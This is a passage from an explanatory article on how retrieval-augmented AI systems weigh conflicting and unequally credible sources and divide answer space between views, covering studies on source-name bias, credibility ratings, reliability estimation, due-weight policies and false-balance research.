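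D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when one of the tables appears twice.

The model was trained on 1,500 conflict pairs with newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested with government offices and social media users as sources. When a government table conflicted with one that had no source, training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept most of its preference for the government table without repetition, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When government conflicted with social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

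Schuster and colleagues trained only Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and tested it on multiple-choice questions that allowed no reasoning. They acknowledge that in their artificial setting, deleting the duplicate table would work just as well. In a real collection, repeated information is harder to find, and deleting it without checking the sources could throw away real corroboration.

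### Preferences for named outlets

Models' training data includes information about the reputations of real news outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 news events. For each event, the models had to choose between three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The articles came from AllSides, a site that sorts news coverage by political leaning. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the text unchanged, the larger models' choices shifted noticeably with the names, favouring articles labelled as coming from left-leaning and centrist outlets. Instructing the models not to favour any source did little to change this effect and sometimes strengthened it.

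AllSides labels outlets by political leaning, not accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the models' preferences reflect political bias or the outlets' reputations for accuracy. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable, but some clearly are. For example, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision.

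The form of a source's name also affects how much a model favours it. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it appeared under its own name, but in 53% under its X account name. An index should therefore store one standard name for each source.

Khan and colleagues used fairly small models that are now old, but newer ones also have strong preferences. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers through live web searches with 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash. They worked out which websites each model favoured among items that met the same requirements. They then looked at pairs in which one item met an extra requirement and the model selected only one of the two. Models selected the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured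 site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. These figures are medians across models and types of request.

Items from different sites can differ in ways that a list of requirements misses, so a second test, in which Song and colleagues kept each item's text and swapped only the website names, is more conclusive. GPT-5.6-Luna selected the same item 14 to 27 percentage points more often under the name of a favoured site. A model that accepts a worse hotel because of its website may also accept a weaker claim because of its publisher, although choosing a hotel isn't the same as judging whether a claim is true.

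The researchers also showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three models to pick the better of two products from shops with invented names. When one shop supplied the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models learned to treat its name as a sign of quality, and later chose its product 70% to 75% of the time over an equally good one from another shop. When the shop supplied the better product in half of the examples, the models chose its product about half the time.

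The shortcut is reasonable when better information is missing, and models rely on it less when that information is available. Adding the same price to both product descriptions reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. A designer of a RAG system could similarly give the model each study's date, method and sample size, so that it relies less on the journal's name.

### Marks of quality in the text

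Text can also look credible in itself, for example because it cites research or has a neutral tone. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) examined these features in an earlier experiment, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, which left out web addresses and other information about the source. They collected web pages with opposite answers to contentious questions such as "Is aspartame linked to cancer?", gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which one its answer followed. A passage's win rate is the share of contests it wins against passages with the opposite answer.

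Wan and colleagues then edited the passages. Adding scientific references or more information, or rewriting the text in an objective tone, had no effect on the win rate or lowered it. Edits that made a passage look more relevant raised it substantially, even crude ones such as adding an opening sentence to say that the text was about the question. Studies of credibility have usually found the opposite emphasis in people.

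The models tested were GPT-4, an early Claude and several open models from 2023, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. The finding doesn't conflict with the later ones, because Wan and colleagues tested how a passage was written, while the later experiments tested who published it. A model with either preference still needs to check whether the evidence is good. Reference lists are easy to add, so a model that favored a passage for having one, without reading the list, would be no safer than a model that ignored the list.

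### Adding media ratings to the system

Designers can give a model information about its sources' credibility instead of leaving the model to judge it. A false report once claimed that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. A search returns both a BBC article with his denial and an article from Mehr, an Iranian news agency, that repeats the claim. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, by Ge, Wu and colleagues, introduces CONFACT, a benchmark built from cases like this.

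The researchers started with 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had judged, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and collected the top ten Google results for each question. They kept the 611 claims for which GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages. Human annotators agreed that the evidence conflicted for 287 of these.

The information about outlets comes from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates outlets for political bias and for factual reliability. Ge and colleagues added it at three different stages:

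- At retrieval, the system discards documents from outlets with low credibility.
- At ranking, it adds credibility to relevance, so that a passage's score is relevance + β × credibility, where β sets how much credibility counts.
- At generation, it places a description of the outlet beside each passage and leaves the weighing to the model.

The table gives results on the 611 claims for two of the three models, using only MBFC ratings. The first number is accuracy and the second is macro-F1, which weights true and false claims equally. Both are percentages.

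| Method | Llama-3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| No source information | 71.4 / 66.1 | 77.6 / 70.8 |
| Majority vote of the passages | 79.9 / 46.0 | 79.5 / 45.8 |
| Ratings at retrieval | 71.5 / 66.3 | 77.7 / 71.0 |
| Ratings at ranking | 67.8 / 62.8 | 75.1 / 67.8 |
| Ratings at generation | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.9 / 73.1 |
| No source information, model reasons first | 77.6 / 68.5 | 75.5 / 71.5 |
| Ratings at generation, model reasons first | 78.1 / 68.3 | 76.9 / 73.9 |

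Accuracy is misleading here because the correct answer is "no" for 486 of the 611 claims. A program that always answered "no" would score 79.5%. The majority vote has about the same accuracy, and its low F1 shows that it rarely identifies a true claim.

Ratings helped most at generation, but only slightly. They raised F1 by about two points when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, Mistral gained 2.4 points and Llama-3.1 gained nothing. Ge and colleagues report a ten-point F1 gain for Llama-3.1, but comparing results with and without ratings under the same prompt is a fairer measure of what the ratings contribute.

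Adding credibility at the ranking stage made the results worse. A passage from a respected outlet can rank highly even when it has little to do with the claim. In an invented example with β = 0.8, a local website that reports the disputed event directly has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.3, so it scores 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.14. A national newspaper that mentions the event in passing has a relevance of 0.5 and a credibility of 0.95, so it scores 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1.26. The newspaper ranks higher, although it contains almost no evidence.

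Filtering at retrieval barely changed the scores. It also risks removing counter-evidence, and the model may need to have a false claim and its rebuttal together in context to identify the claim as false. At the generation stage, the model still has every passage and can give weight to a doubtful outlet when its evidence in a particular case is good.

### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

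No rating site covers every source, and a company's internal documents have no ratings at all. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose a system called RA-RAG that estimates reliability from how often sources agree. It works as follows:

1. The system prepares a set of test questions and answers each one separately from every source. If a source contains nothing relevant, the answer is "I don't know".
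2. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the answer with the largest total weight wins, and answers with the same meaning count together.
3. The reliability w of a source is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
4. The source's new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new weights until they stop changing.

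With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, and a reliability of 0.1 gives −0.1. To answer a user's question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable until it has relevant answers from four, then takes a weighted vote.

With 1,000 sources, stopping at four cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.7, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. As in CONFACT, credibility was of little use without relevance, since accuracy was only 68.9% when Hwang and colleagues used the four most reliable sources whether or not they had anything relevant.

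In the hardest test, some of the nine sources were right 90% of the time and the others 10%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a standard set of questions, with Llama-3-8B as the model. The last column gives the results for a system that is given each source's true reliability.

| Unreliable sources | Ordinary RAG | Unweighted vote | RA-RAG | True reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
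| 1 of 9 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 of 9 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

The method can identify two good sources among seven bad ones because of how Hwang and colleagues built the test. For each question, they wrote nine different wrong answers and gave one at random to each source that was due to be wrong. Bad sources therefore seldom agreed with each other, while good sources often did.

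The method would fail badly if the bad sources shared their errors. Suppose seven sources always give the same answer, which is wrong 90% of the time, and two independent sources are right 90% of the time. The seven win every vote in the first round, so their estimated reliability is 1 and their weight is 8. Each of the other two matches the winning answer only when both it and the seven are right, which happens about 9% of the time, so its weight is about −0.2 and the seven keep winning in later rounds.

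Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on three real sources: two politicians, whose claims the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged, and a breaking-news account on X. The system checked each claim against the top 20 results from Google News.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
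| X account | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates are close and put the three sources in the right order. However, the news search may have found reports of PolitiFact's own verdicts, which would make the politicians' claims easy to check. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare. Because it estimates reliability in advance, it would also miss a sudden change, such as a hacker taking over a trusted account.

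### Log-odds weights and independence

Probability theory gives a rule for how much weight a source deserves, and the rule shows exactly where independence matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand. A source that is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source contributes a weight of

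ln(p / (1 − p))

A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, because its answer carries no information. One that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

In the town bridge example, suppose 1931 and 1936 are the only candidates. The town archive, which is right 90% of the time, gives 1931 and has a weight of 2.20. Several travel sites, each right 60% of the time, give 1936 and have a weight of 0.41 each.

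| Sources for 1936 | Weight for 1936 | Weight for 1931 | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sites | 1.22 | 2.20 | 73% |
| Six independent sites | 2.43 | 2.20 | 44% |
| Six copies of one text | 0.41 | 2.20 | 86% |

The archive outweighs three mediocre sites but not six. If the six sites copied the same guidebook, they should count as one source, which the archive easily outweighs. Counting the copies separately would lower the probability of the correct year from 86% to 44%.

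The rule assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. In practice, many sources fall between full independence and copying. Two newspapers may send their own reporters to an event but take the number of casualties from the same agency report. A rough correction, borrowed from survey statistics, replaces n sources with an effective number

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between their errors. With r = 0.5, six sites count as 1.7 and have a total weight of about 0.7, well below the archive's.

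The difficulty is finding r. A shared unusual mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer, because good sources agree on correct answers anyway, while two people working separately would seldom invent the same wrong year. A system can also look for identical sentences, shared owners and citations of the same original document. It should check for copying before it counts votes, because copies may make the wrong answer look like the consensus.

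The value of p can also be wrong. A travel site may be right about opening hours 95% of the time and about history 60% of the time, so a designer who measures a site's reliability on one subject shouldn't use the same figure for another.

### Minorities, small outlets and poorly rated regions

Credibility scores give some accounts less influence than others, and those accounts may belong to people who already have little influence. This objection has some merit against all of the methods above, though for different reasons.

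Small outlets are at a disadvantage because their records are short. Suppose fact-checkers have examined 20 claims from a local paper and found 19 correct, and 1,000 claims from a national one and found 950 correct. Both are right 95% of the time. To avoid trusting a lucky streak, a designer might start every outlet with an imaginary record of 6 correct claims out of 10. The local paper then has 25 out of 30, for a log-odds weight of 1.61, and the national paper has 956 out of 1,010, for a weight of 2.87. This caution is justified, but it gives the national paper almost twice the influence for the same accuracy. Treating unrated outlets as unreliable does far more harm, because it can remove most of a region's press.

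Cross-checking creates a different problem by penalizing some accurate sources. RA-RAG lowers a source's reliability whenever the source disagrees with the winning answer, so a minority newspaper loses weight when it is right and the others are wrong. This happens when several outlets with more power repeat a denial of its story. If only one outlet covers a story, it isn't penalized, because RA-RAG records the others' answers as "I don't know".

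A fixed ranking of institutions above individuals can also go wrong. In the Bessarabia case, a system that always ranked government statements higher would favour the Soviet authorities' account over that of the people they deported. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but warn that private interests can capture institutions and that marginalised people may be more credible than official sources on matters that affect them.

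Expert ratings have advantages over casual judgement. The annotators of CONFACT rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also judged 69.8% of the sources that MBFC flagged as unreliable to be trustworthy. People without training in the field seem to judge an outlet partly by how familiar it is, which also puts small outlets at a disadvantage.

But the ratings have gaps, and automatic methods don't fill them well. In one version of their system, Ge and colleagues had a language model search for information on outlets that MBFC doesn't cover and write descriptions of them. When the system used these descriptions to discard documents, the accuracy of Llama-3.1 fell from 71.5% to 67.1%. When Llama-3.1 read them alongside the passages, its accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.0%, although the accuracy of the other two models hardly changed. A wrong description does more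 damage when it causes the system to discard a document than when the model can weigh the description against the text.

These experiments don't establish whether MBFC rates all countries and political sides fairly. A system that relies on one organisation's ratings inherits any bias the raters have. To test for this, a researcher could check individual claims from outlets with the same rating in different regions. If the outlets in one region were more accurate than their ratings implied, the raters would be treating that region too harshly.

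Factual reliability and political leaning are separate qualities, which answers part of the objection. A trade union's newspaper may support every strike and still report the number of strikers correctly. If a single score marked the paper down for its politics, the system would give its figures less weight for no good reason. MBFC already rates the two separately, and a system can store both ratings. It can use factual reliability to weigh claims of fact, and political leaning to attribute opinions and check that it has retrieved more than one side.

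Separate scores also let a system use sources that are unreliable on facts. Mehr is a poor source for why a French footballer left his team, but it may be a good one for how Iranian state media present a story. A filter that discards Mehr because of its rating would lose that information, while a system that keeps the document can cite it for the position and look elsewhere for the facts.

An outlet's reliability and political leaning are hard to separate fully in practice, because its politics affect which facts it reports. A newspaper can get every sentence right but never mention crimes committed by its own political side. A reliability score based on checking published claims can't detect these omissions, so a system needs sources with different leanings even when all of them are accurate. The scores alone also can't determine how much space an answer should give a credible minority view,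 because that also depends on the strength of its evidence.

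## Deciding how much space each view receives

A system that has found documents on both sides of a question and roughly judged their reliability still has to decide how much of its answer to give each side. If it gives each side 200 words, many readers will assume that the two have similar support.

A designer could give every view equal space, allocate space in proportion to the number of people who hold each view or the strength of its evidence, or guarantee a minimum to every view with enough support. Depending on the choice, a minority view could receive anywhere from half the answer to none of it.

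### Four rules applied to one case

Suppose someone asks whether a food preservative is safe at the permitted dose. In this invented case, 97% of toxicologists and 60% of the public think it is safe, and a review of the studies puts the probability that it is safe at 99%. The answer will be 400 words long.

The guaranteed minimum needs two settings: the support t that a view needs in order to qualify, and the minimum share m that each qualifying view receives. If n views qualify, the system divides the remaining space in proportion to their support:

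share = m + (1 − nm) × s

where s is the view's share of the support for all qualifying views. With m = 10% and support measured among toxicologists, the view that the preservative is unsafe receives 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.03 = 12.4% of the answer.

| Rule | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | Words for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 50% | 50% | 200 |
| Share of the public | 60% | 40% | 160 |
| Share of toxicologists | 97% | 3% | 12 |
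| Strength of evidence | 99% | 1% | 4 |
| Minimum of 10%, threshold 2% of toxicologists | 87.6% | 12.4% | 50 |
| Minimum of 10%, threshold 5% of toxicologists | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Equal space suits questions where a formal procedure, such as a referendum, has fixed the sides. Prosser (2016), in *BBC issues editorial guidelines for EU referendum*, reports that the BBC aimed for a "broad balance" between the two sides before the vote on British membership of the European Union. For daily programmes, this normally meant a balance across each week, and the guidelines ruled out using a mathematical formula or a stopwatch. Without such a procedure, the number of sides depends on how someone groups the views. If the preservative's critics split into a group that blames it for allergies and another that blames it for cancer, each of the three sides gets a third of the space, and the critics' total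 rises from 50% to 67% without any new evidence.

Dividing space by the number of people who hold each view suits questions about opinion itself, such as "What do people think of this preservative?" The answer should then reflect the spread of opinion in the population, which O-RAG is designed to reproduce. On the safety question, the same rule gives 160 words to doubts that few toxicologists share. Polling specialists instead of the public helps, but a poll counts how many people take each side without measuring how confident they are. If every toxicologist thought the preservative was 60% likely to be safe, the poll would show unanimous support for a conclusion that the evidence barely favours.

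Strength of evidence is the natural rule for dividing space on questions of fact, but a system can't apply it literally. If a view's share comes to four words, that is too few to state it, so the system has to give it a full sentence or leave it out. The system may also need more words to explain why a claim is wrong than to state what is right. If an early study linked a preservative to cancer and later ones found no link, explaining this might take 60 words that discuss the minority view without supporting it. A designer who measures space should therefore count arguments for a view separately from assessments of it.

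A guaranteed minimum works best for questions of policy or value with several serious positions, such as whether food labels should warn about the preservative. It gives a small group's position enough words to be understood. The drawback is that space drops suddenly at the threshold; in the table, raising the threshold from 2% to 5% takes the critics from 50 words to none.

Many questions need more than one rule, which is another reason to split a question into claims before answering it. If someone asks whether the government should ban the preservative, the system can divide space according to the evidence when it discusses safety, report the 60% and 40% as a fact about public opinion, and give each view a minimum amount of space when it discusses whether a state should restrict a safe product that many people distrust.

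Some designs allot space without a deliberate rule. In *Search Plurality*, Dudy (2025) proposes replacing the ranked list of search results with labelled areas on the screen, one for each category of result, with sizes that depend on the number of items in each category. That number measures how much people have published, which is a poor guide to how many people hold a view or how good their evidence is.

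Dudy wants to give underrepresented communities a prominent place without endorsing conspiracy theorists. Counting items cannot distinguish the two groups, since both may have published little, so someone has to decide. Dudy would leave the decision to a wide group of participants, as Wikipedia does. Dudy also acknowledges that the format suits exploration better than looking up a fact.

### Due weight at Wikipedia and the BBC

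Under Wikipedia's policy on due and undue weight, an article should represent every significant view that reliable sources have published, in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Editors leave the views of tiny minorities out of general articles, though they may describe them in separate articles. For example, the article on the Earth doesn't discuss the modern belief that the Earth is flat, which has its own article.

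Under this policy, support among the general public doesn't affect how much space a view receives. An article on the preservative would mention the 40% who distrust it only as a fact about public opinion. The policy also relies on editors' judgment of sources, because a view gains space only through publications they accept as reliable.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces a rule of "due impartiality" on British broadcasters, including the BBC. Its *Broadcasting Code* (2019) defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, and states that broadcasters need not divide time equally or represent every argument. On major political controversies, however, they must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give them due weight. The code contains no formula for this, and Ofcom considers each case on its facts, according to its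 guidance, *Due Impartiality and Due Accuracy and Undue Prominence of Views and Opinions* (2025).

For many controversies, the code lets a broadcaster achieve impartiality over a series of programmes, so one programme can concentrate on one side if another covers the rest. An AI system can't rely on this, because a user may read only one answer on the subject. The rule for major controversies is a closer model. It requires the range of views to appear in each programme, or in clearly linked programmes broadcast around the same time.

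The BBC's coverage of climate change shows how due impartiality can move away from equal treatment. In an interview with the journalism organisation Poynter (2020), a BBC representative conceded that the broadcaster had been slow to give up a both-sides standard on the issue. The BBC dropped that standard in autumn 2018, after considering where "the overwhelming weight of scientific opinion" lay. It has since revised its editorial guidelines, and the current version took effect in September 2025. The trade magazine Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that the section on impartiality now comes before the one on accuracy, though this order does not determine what an editor should do when the two conflict.

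### Rules for AI systems

AI developers have written similar rules for their models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company wants Claude to handle political topics. Claude should stay factually accurate on every topic, avoid unsolicited political opinions and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. If a user asks for the best case for a position, Claude should usually be able to make it in a way the position's supporters would recognise. It should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

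That last condition lets Claude apply different rules to different questions. Whether the preservative is safe would probably count as a matter of empirical consensus, so Claude could state the answer, while a proposed ban would call for several perspectives. But Anthropic doesn't define how much agreement makes a consensus, and companies that build products on Claude may set other rules.

Anthropic tests its models with pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite political sides, such as one on Democratic healthcare policy and one on Republican healthcare policy. The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether the two replies had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%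 and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

The score measures something close to equal space, which is reasonable when the two requests come from rival parties. But suppose one request were for research showing the preservative is safe and the other for research showing it is dangerous. An accurate model would have much stronger evidence for the first reply than for the second, and the grader might mark it down for the difference.

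A model can score high for even-handedness by giving partisans on each side equally one-sided answers. Anthropic separately measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of replies, and the next three models in 31% to 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest for even-handedness, was not among these four.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) summarises the Model Spec's principle "Seek the truth together" as objectivity by default, with the user in control. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Premises affect how much space each view receives. If a user asks why the preservative is poisoning children, an answer that accepts the premise gives no space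 to the view that the preservative is safe.

OpenAI's bias test includes a category called asymmetric coverage. A reply fails if it emphasises one perspective or omits others where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", unless the user asked for one side. The category covers only legitimate viewpoints, but its definition has no criteria for recognising them.

The test had about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the worst scores of the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. The 2025 GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. One-sided coverage was among the three most common forms of bias, and strongly charged liberal questions distorted the answers most.

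OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any political bias. That figure is low partly because it covers all replies, and few users ask politically slanted questions. The test excluded web search, which OpenAI says involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection. The results therefore don't show whether ChatGPT divides space fairly among views when it answers from retrieved documents.

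The US government has rules for the language models it buys. Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is a memorandum that puts into practice an executive order by President Trump. It sets two principles:

- Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
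- Under "ideological neutrality", models must not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The first principle suggests allotting space by evidence, but the memorandum has no rule for how much space a disputed view should get. It requires agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and lets them end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies must ask for the vendor's usage policy, a summary of the model, resources for users and a way for users to give feedback. They may also ask for the instructions on how the model responds when reliable information conflicts, and for the results of bias tests such as paired prompts.

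The memorandum exempts national security systems and does not regulate chatbots that companies offer to the public. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists it as in force since 11 March 2026. It lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

All of these rules depend on a term that nobody has defined precisely, such as "significant" views, "consensus", "legitimate" viewpoints or "reliable" information. An editor can interpret such a term case by case, but the designer of an automated system has to turn it into a number, a list of sources or an instruction for a model to interpret. The designer can at least publish the result so that users know which views the system leaves out.

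### How readers respond to two opposing comments

False balance misleads readers even when they can see the true figures. Koehler (2016) tested this in several experiments, reported in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* All participants saw a table with the complete count of experts on each side of an issue. One group saw only the table, and another also read a comment from one expert on each side. The second group knew that the comments had been chosen to represent opposite sides.

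One experiment used film critics as the experts. Some of the films had largely positive reviews, averaging at least 82 out of 100, and others had divided the critics and scored just below 50. Another experiment used real economists' opinions on economic questions. According to the University of Waterloo's *We're easily confused about what experts really think*, those opinions came from a panel convened by the University of Chicago.

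Participants who read the two comments distinguished less clearly between issues with strong agreement and issues without it. They also perceived less agreement in general and, on issues where agreement was high, were less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that they were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

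Koehler suggests several possible causes but does not test which is responsible. Readers may not account for how the comments were chosen. Two opposing comments may make them picture experts as evenly split, which would pull their estimates towards the middle. The conflict may make them less certain about everything, or the comments may seem to cancel out and weaken the effect of the count. If the pairing itself is the cause, an answer that quotes one expert from each side could mislead readers even if one quotation is much shorter.

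The earlier experiments that Koehler reviews gave less consistent results. Newspaper articles that mentioned the discredited link between vaccines and autism alongside the expert view made readers perceive more disagreement among experts. In another study, a comment from a dissenting climate expert had no reliable effect, but contrary research findings did. In another, opposing articles increased uncertainty about one scientific issue and reduced it about another. These studies compared articles that differed in many ways, whereas Koehler's groups saw the same table.

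Koehler measured what people thought experts believed, not their own opinions on the issues. Megan Imundo and David Rapp studied climate change, where the distinction matters for public policy. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes their finding that false balance can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. The effect held whoever presented the contrary view, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. A statement emphasising the broader expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers.

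This finding is compatible with Koehler's because the two studies made different comparisons. Koehler found that people who had both exact figures and comments judged the consensus less accurately than people who had only the figures. Imundo and Rapp found that adding a consensus statement to a balanced account improves readers' judgement. Such a statement can therefore reduce the harm without removing it. Wording may matter too, since a sentence that stresses the consensus is harder to overlook than a row in a table. A designer who includes a fringe view should state the weight of evidence in plain words.

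Readers may still prefer to see opposing sides. Chen and colleagues compared Google with their own search prototype, which shows views for and against. Ten participants saw both systems' results for 30 questions on controversial topics from the 2020 US presidential debates. Both systems displayed the same ten articles per question in nearly identical interfaces. Participants preferred the prototype in 63% of their 300 votes and found it more comprehensive in 74%.

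Only ten people cast the 300 votes, so these percentages are less certain than the number of votes suggests. Some participants also thought the prototype was the more biased of the two because it openly labelled each article's position. The experiment measured preference, so it can't show whether people understood the evidence more accurately. Sorting articles into "for" and "against" could itself create the impression of an even split that Koehler found.

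None of these experiments varied the share of the answer given to a minority view, for example by comparing a tenth with half. A designer therefore has good evidence that pairing opposing experts can mislead, but little evidence for choosing between a minimum share of 5% and one of 15%.

### Leaving a view out

These results support leaving fringe views out of answers about settled facts. A user who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs the answer and perhaps the reason for it, and a paragraph on a campaigner's view could make an established finding look doubtful. An AI system also spreads this error further than a single newspaper article does, because it applies the same rule to every user who asks.

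The objection is that whoever sets the rule decides which questions are settled, and can be wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. YouTube that year banned medical claims that contradicted WHO guidance on how the disease spreads. In July, more than 200 scientists appealed to health authorities to recognise airborne transmission, and by the end of 2021 the WHO had acknowledged it in its guidance. A retrieval system that deferred to the WHO in the spring of 2020 would have left out the correct view or presented it as misinformation.

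A poll of specialists might not have prevented the mistake, because the result would have depended on which specialists it included. Many of the scientists who made the appeal were experts on how particles move through air, while much of the official advice came from infectious disease specialists. The 97% in the preservative example has the same weakness. Toxicologists are an obvious group to ask, but immunologists may know more if the suspected harm is an allergy.

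This example doesn't justify equal space for every dissenter. Suppose a system treats 100 factual questions as settled, and dissenters later prove right on two of them. Omitting dissent every time would hide two correct views from users, while giving it half the space every time would misrepresent the other 98 questions. A single sentence that mentions the dissent and explains why most specialists reject it would misrepresent those 98 much less and still let interested users look into the other two. Koehler's findings suggest that even this sentence may do some harm, so a designer might still omit it from urgent safety warnings.

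The decision should also depend on how new the question is. Three months into an epidemic, specialists have had little time to test a claim, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement that has survived decades of research. A system can omit dissenting documents from its answers but keep them in its index, because deleting them would prevent it from detecting that the evidence has changed. It can then reconsider the threshold when new studies appear.

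Court procedure shows how to be fair to both sides without giving them equal weight. Green (2023), in *The BBC and impartiality*, points out that a judge must hear each side fairly but must then decide, and that impartiality governs how the judge reaches that decision. When the facts are complex, much of the judgment explains why the judge preferred one account to the other.

A retrieval system can divide its work in the same way. It can search equally hard for evidence on both sides and reserve places for each in the retrieved set, without giving them equal space in the answer. The answer to the preservative question could then state that the preservative is safe at the permitted dose, mention that a few toxicologists disagree, and devote most of its remaining words to the studies that decided the matter.

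The comparison with a court is limited because readers of an AI answer cannot appeal to a higher court, as a losing party often can. The closest equivalent in current rules is the feedback channel that the Office of Management and Budget requires vendors to provide, together with each agency's process for reporting outputs that violate the two principles. Complaints alone are a poor guide to which views deserve more space, since organised groups can send thousands of them. But a complaint that cites a study the system has not retrieved gives the designer something specific to check.

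## Writing one answer from contradictory documents

Even when a system retrieves both sides of a dispute, weighs the sources and reserves space for each view, the language model may still write an answer that gives only one side. Models tend to give the same few familiar answers, and varied documents do little to change this.

Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, used open-ended questions, which have many reasonable answers, to measure the problem. They took 100 questions from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real requests to chatbots, and 100 from IssueBench, which covers political and social issues. Four models answered each question ten times, with and without documents from the web. In six of the eight combinations of model and question set, the ten answers covered a narrower range of points with retrieval than without.

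Diversifying the documents helped only slightly. Hu and colleagues tried reranking with MMR, shuffling the documents, searching with several versions of the question, and all three together. With GPT-5.1 on IssueBench, 40.3% of the points in the ten answers were distinct under ordinary RAG, 45.0% with all three techniques, and 42.7% without retrieval.

Hu and colleagues see two causes in the design of RAG systems. Developers build them to find one correct answer, so the model relies on a few passages that seem certain and ignores the rest. The system also keeps no record of the viewpoints it has already used, so it repeats them. Training is a further cause, because people who rate a model's answers tend to reward typical ones. Raising the temperature setting makes a model's choice of words more random, but this does little to widen the range of answers once training has narrowed it. Some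 closed models no longer offer the setting.

### Searching for a missing viewpoint

DIVERGE gives the system a memory of the viewpoints it has covered and makes it look for others:

1. The system answers the question with ordinary RAG and summarises the viewpoints in the answer.
2. The model reads the list of viewpoints so far and names one that is missing.
3. It writes a search query for that viewpoint, and the system searches the web.
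4. A reranker favours documents that are relevant to the new query. It penalises similarity to documents it has already chosen, both in this round and in earlier ones.
5. The model writes an answer from the new viewpoint, then revises it so that it still addresses the original question.
6. The system stores the viewpoint, documents and answer, and returns to step 2 until it has enough answers.

Suppose someone asks whether a town should close its centre to cars, and the first answer discusses air quality and shop sales. The model might identify the views of disabled residents who depend on cars as missing, then search for those views. The reranker in step 4 is a version of MMR, so it can still penalise a rebuttal for discussing the same sales figures as an earlier article.

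Hu and colleagues measure diversity in two ways. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the vectors of the ten answers. For coverage diversity, a language model splits the answers into single claims, and a program removes near-duplicates:

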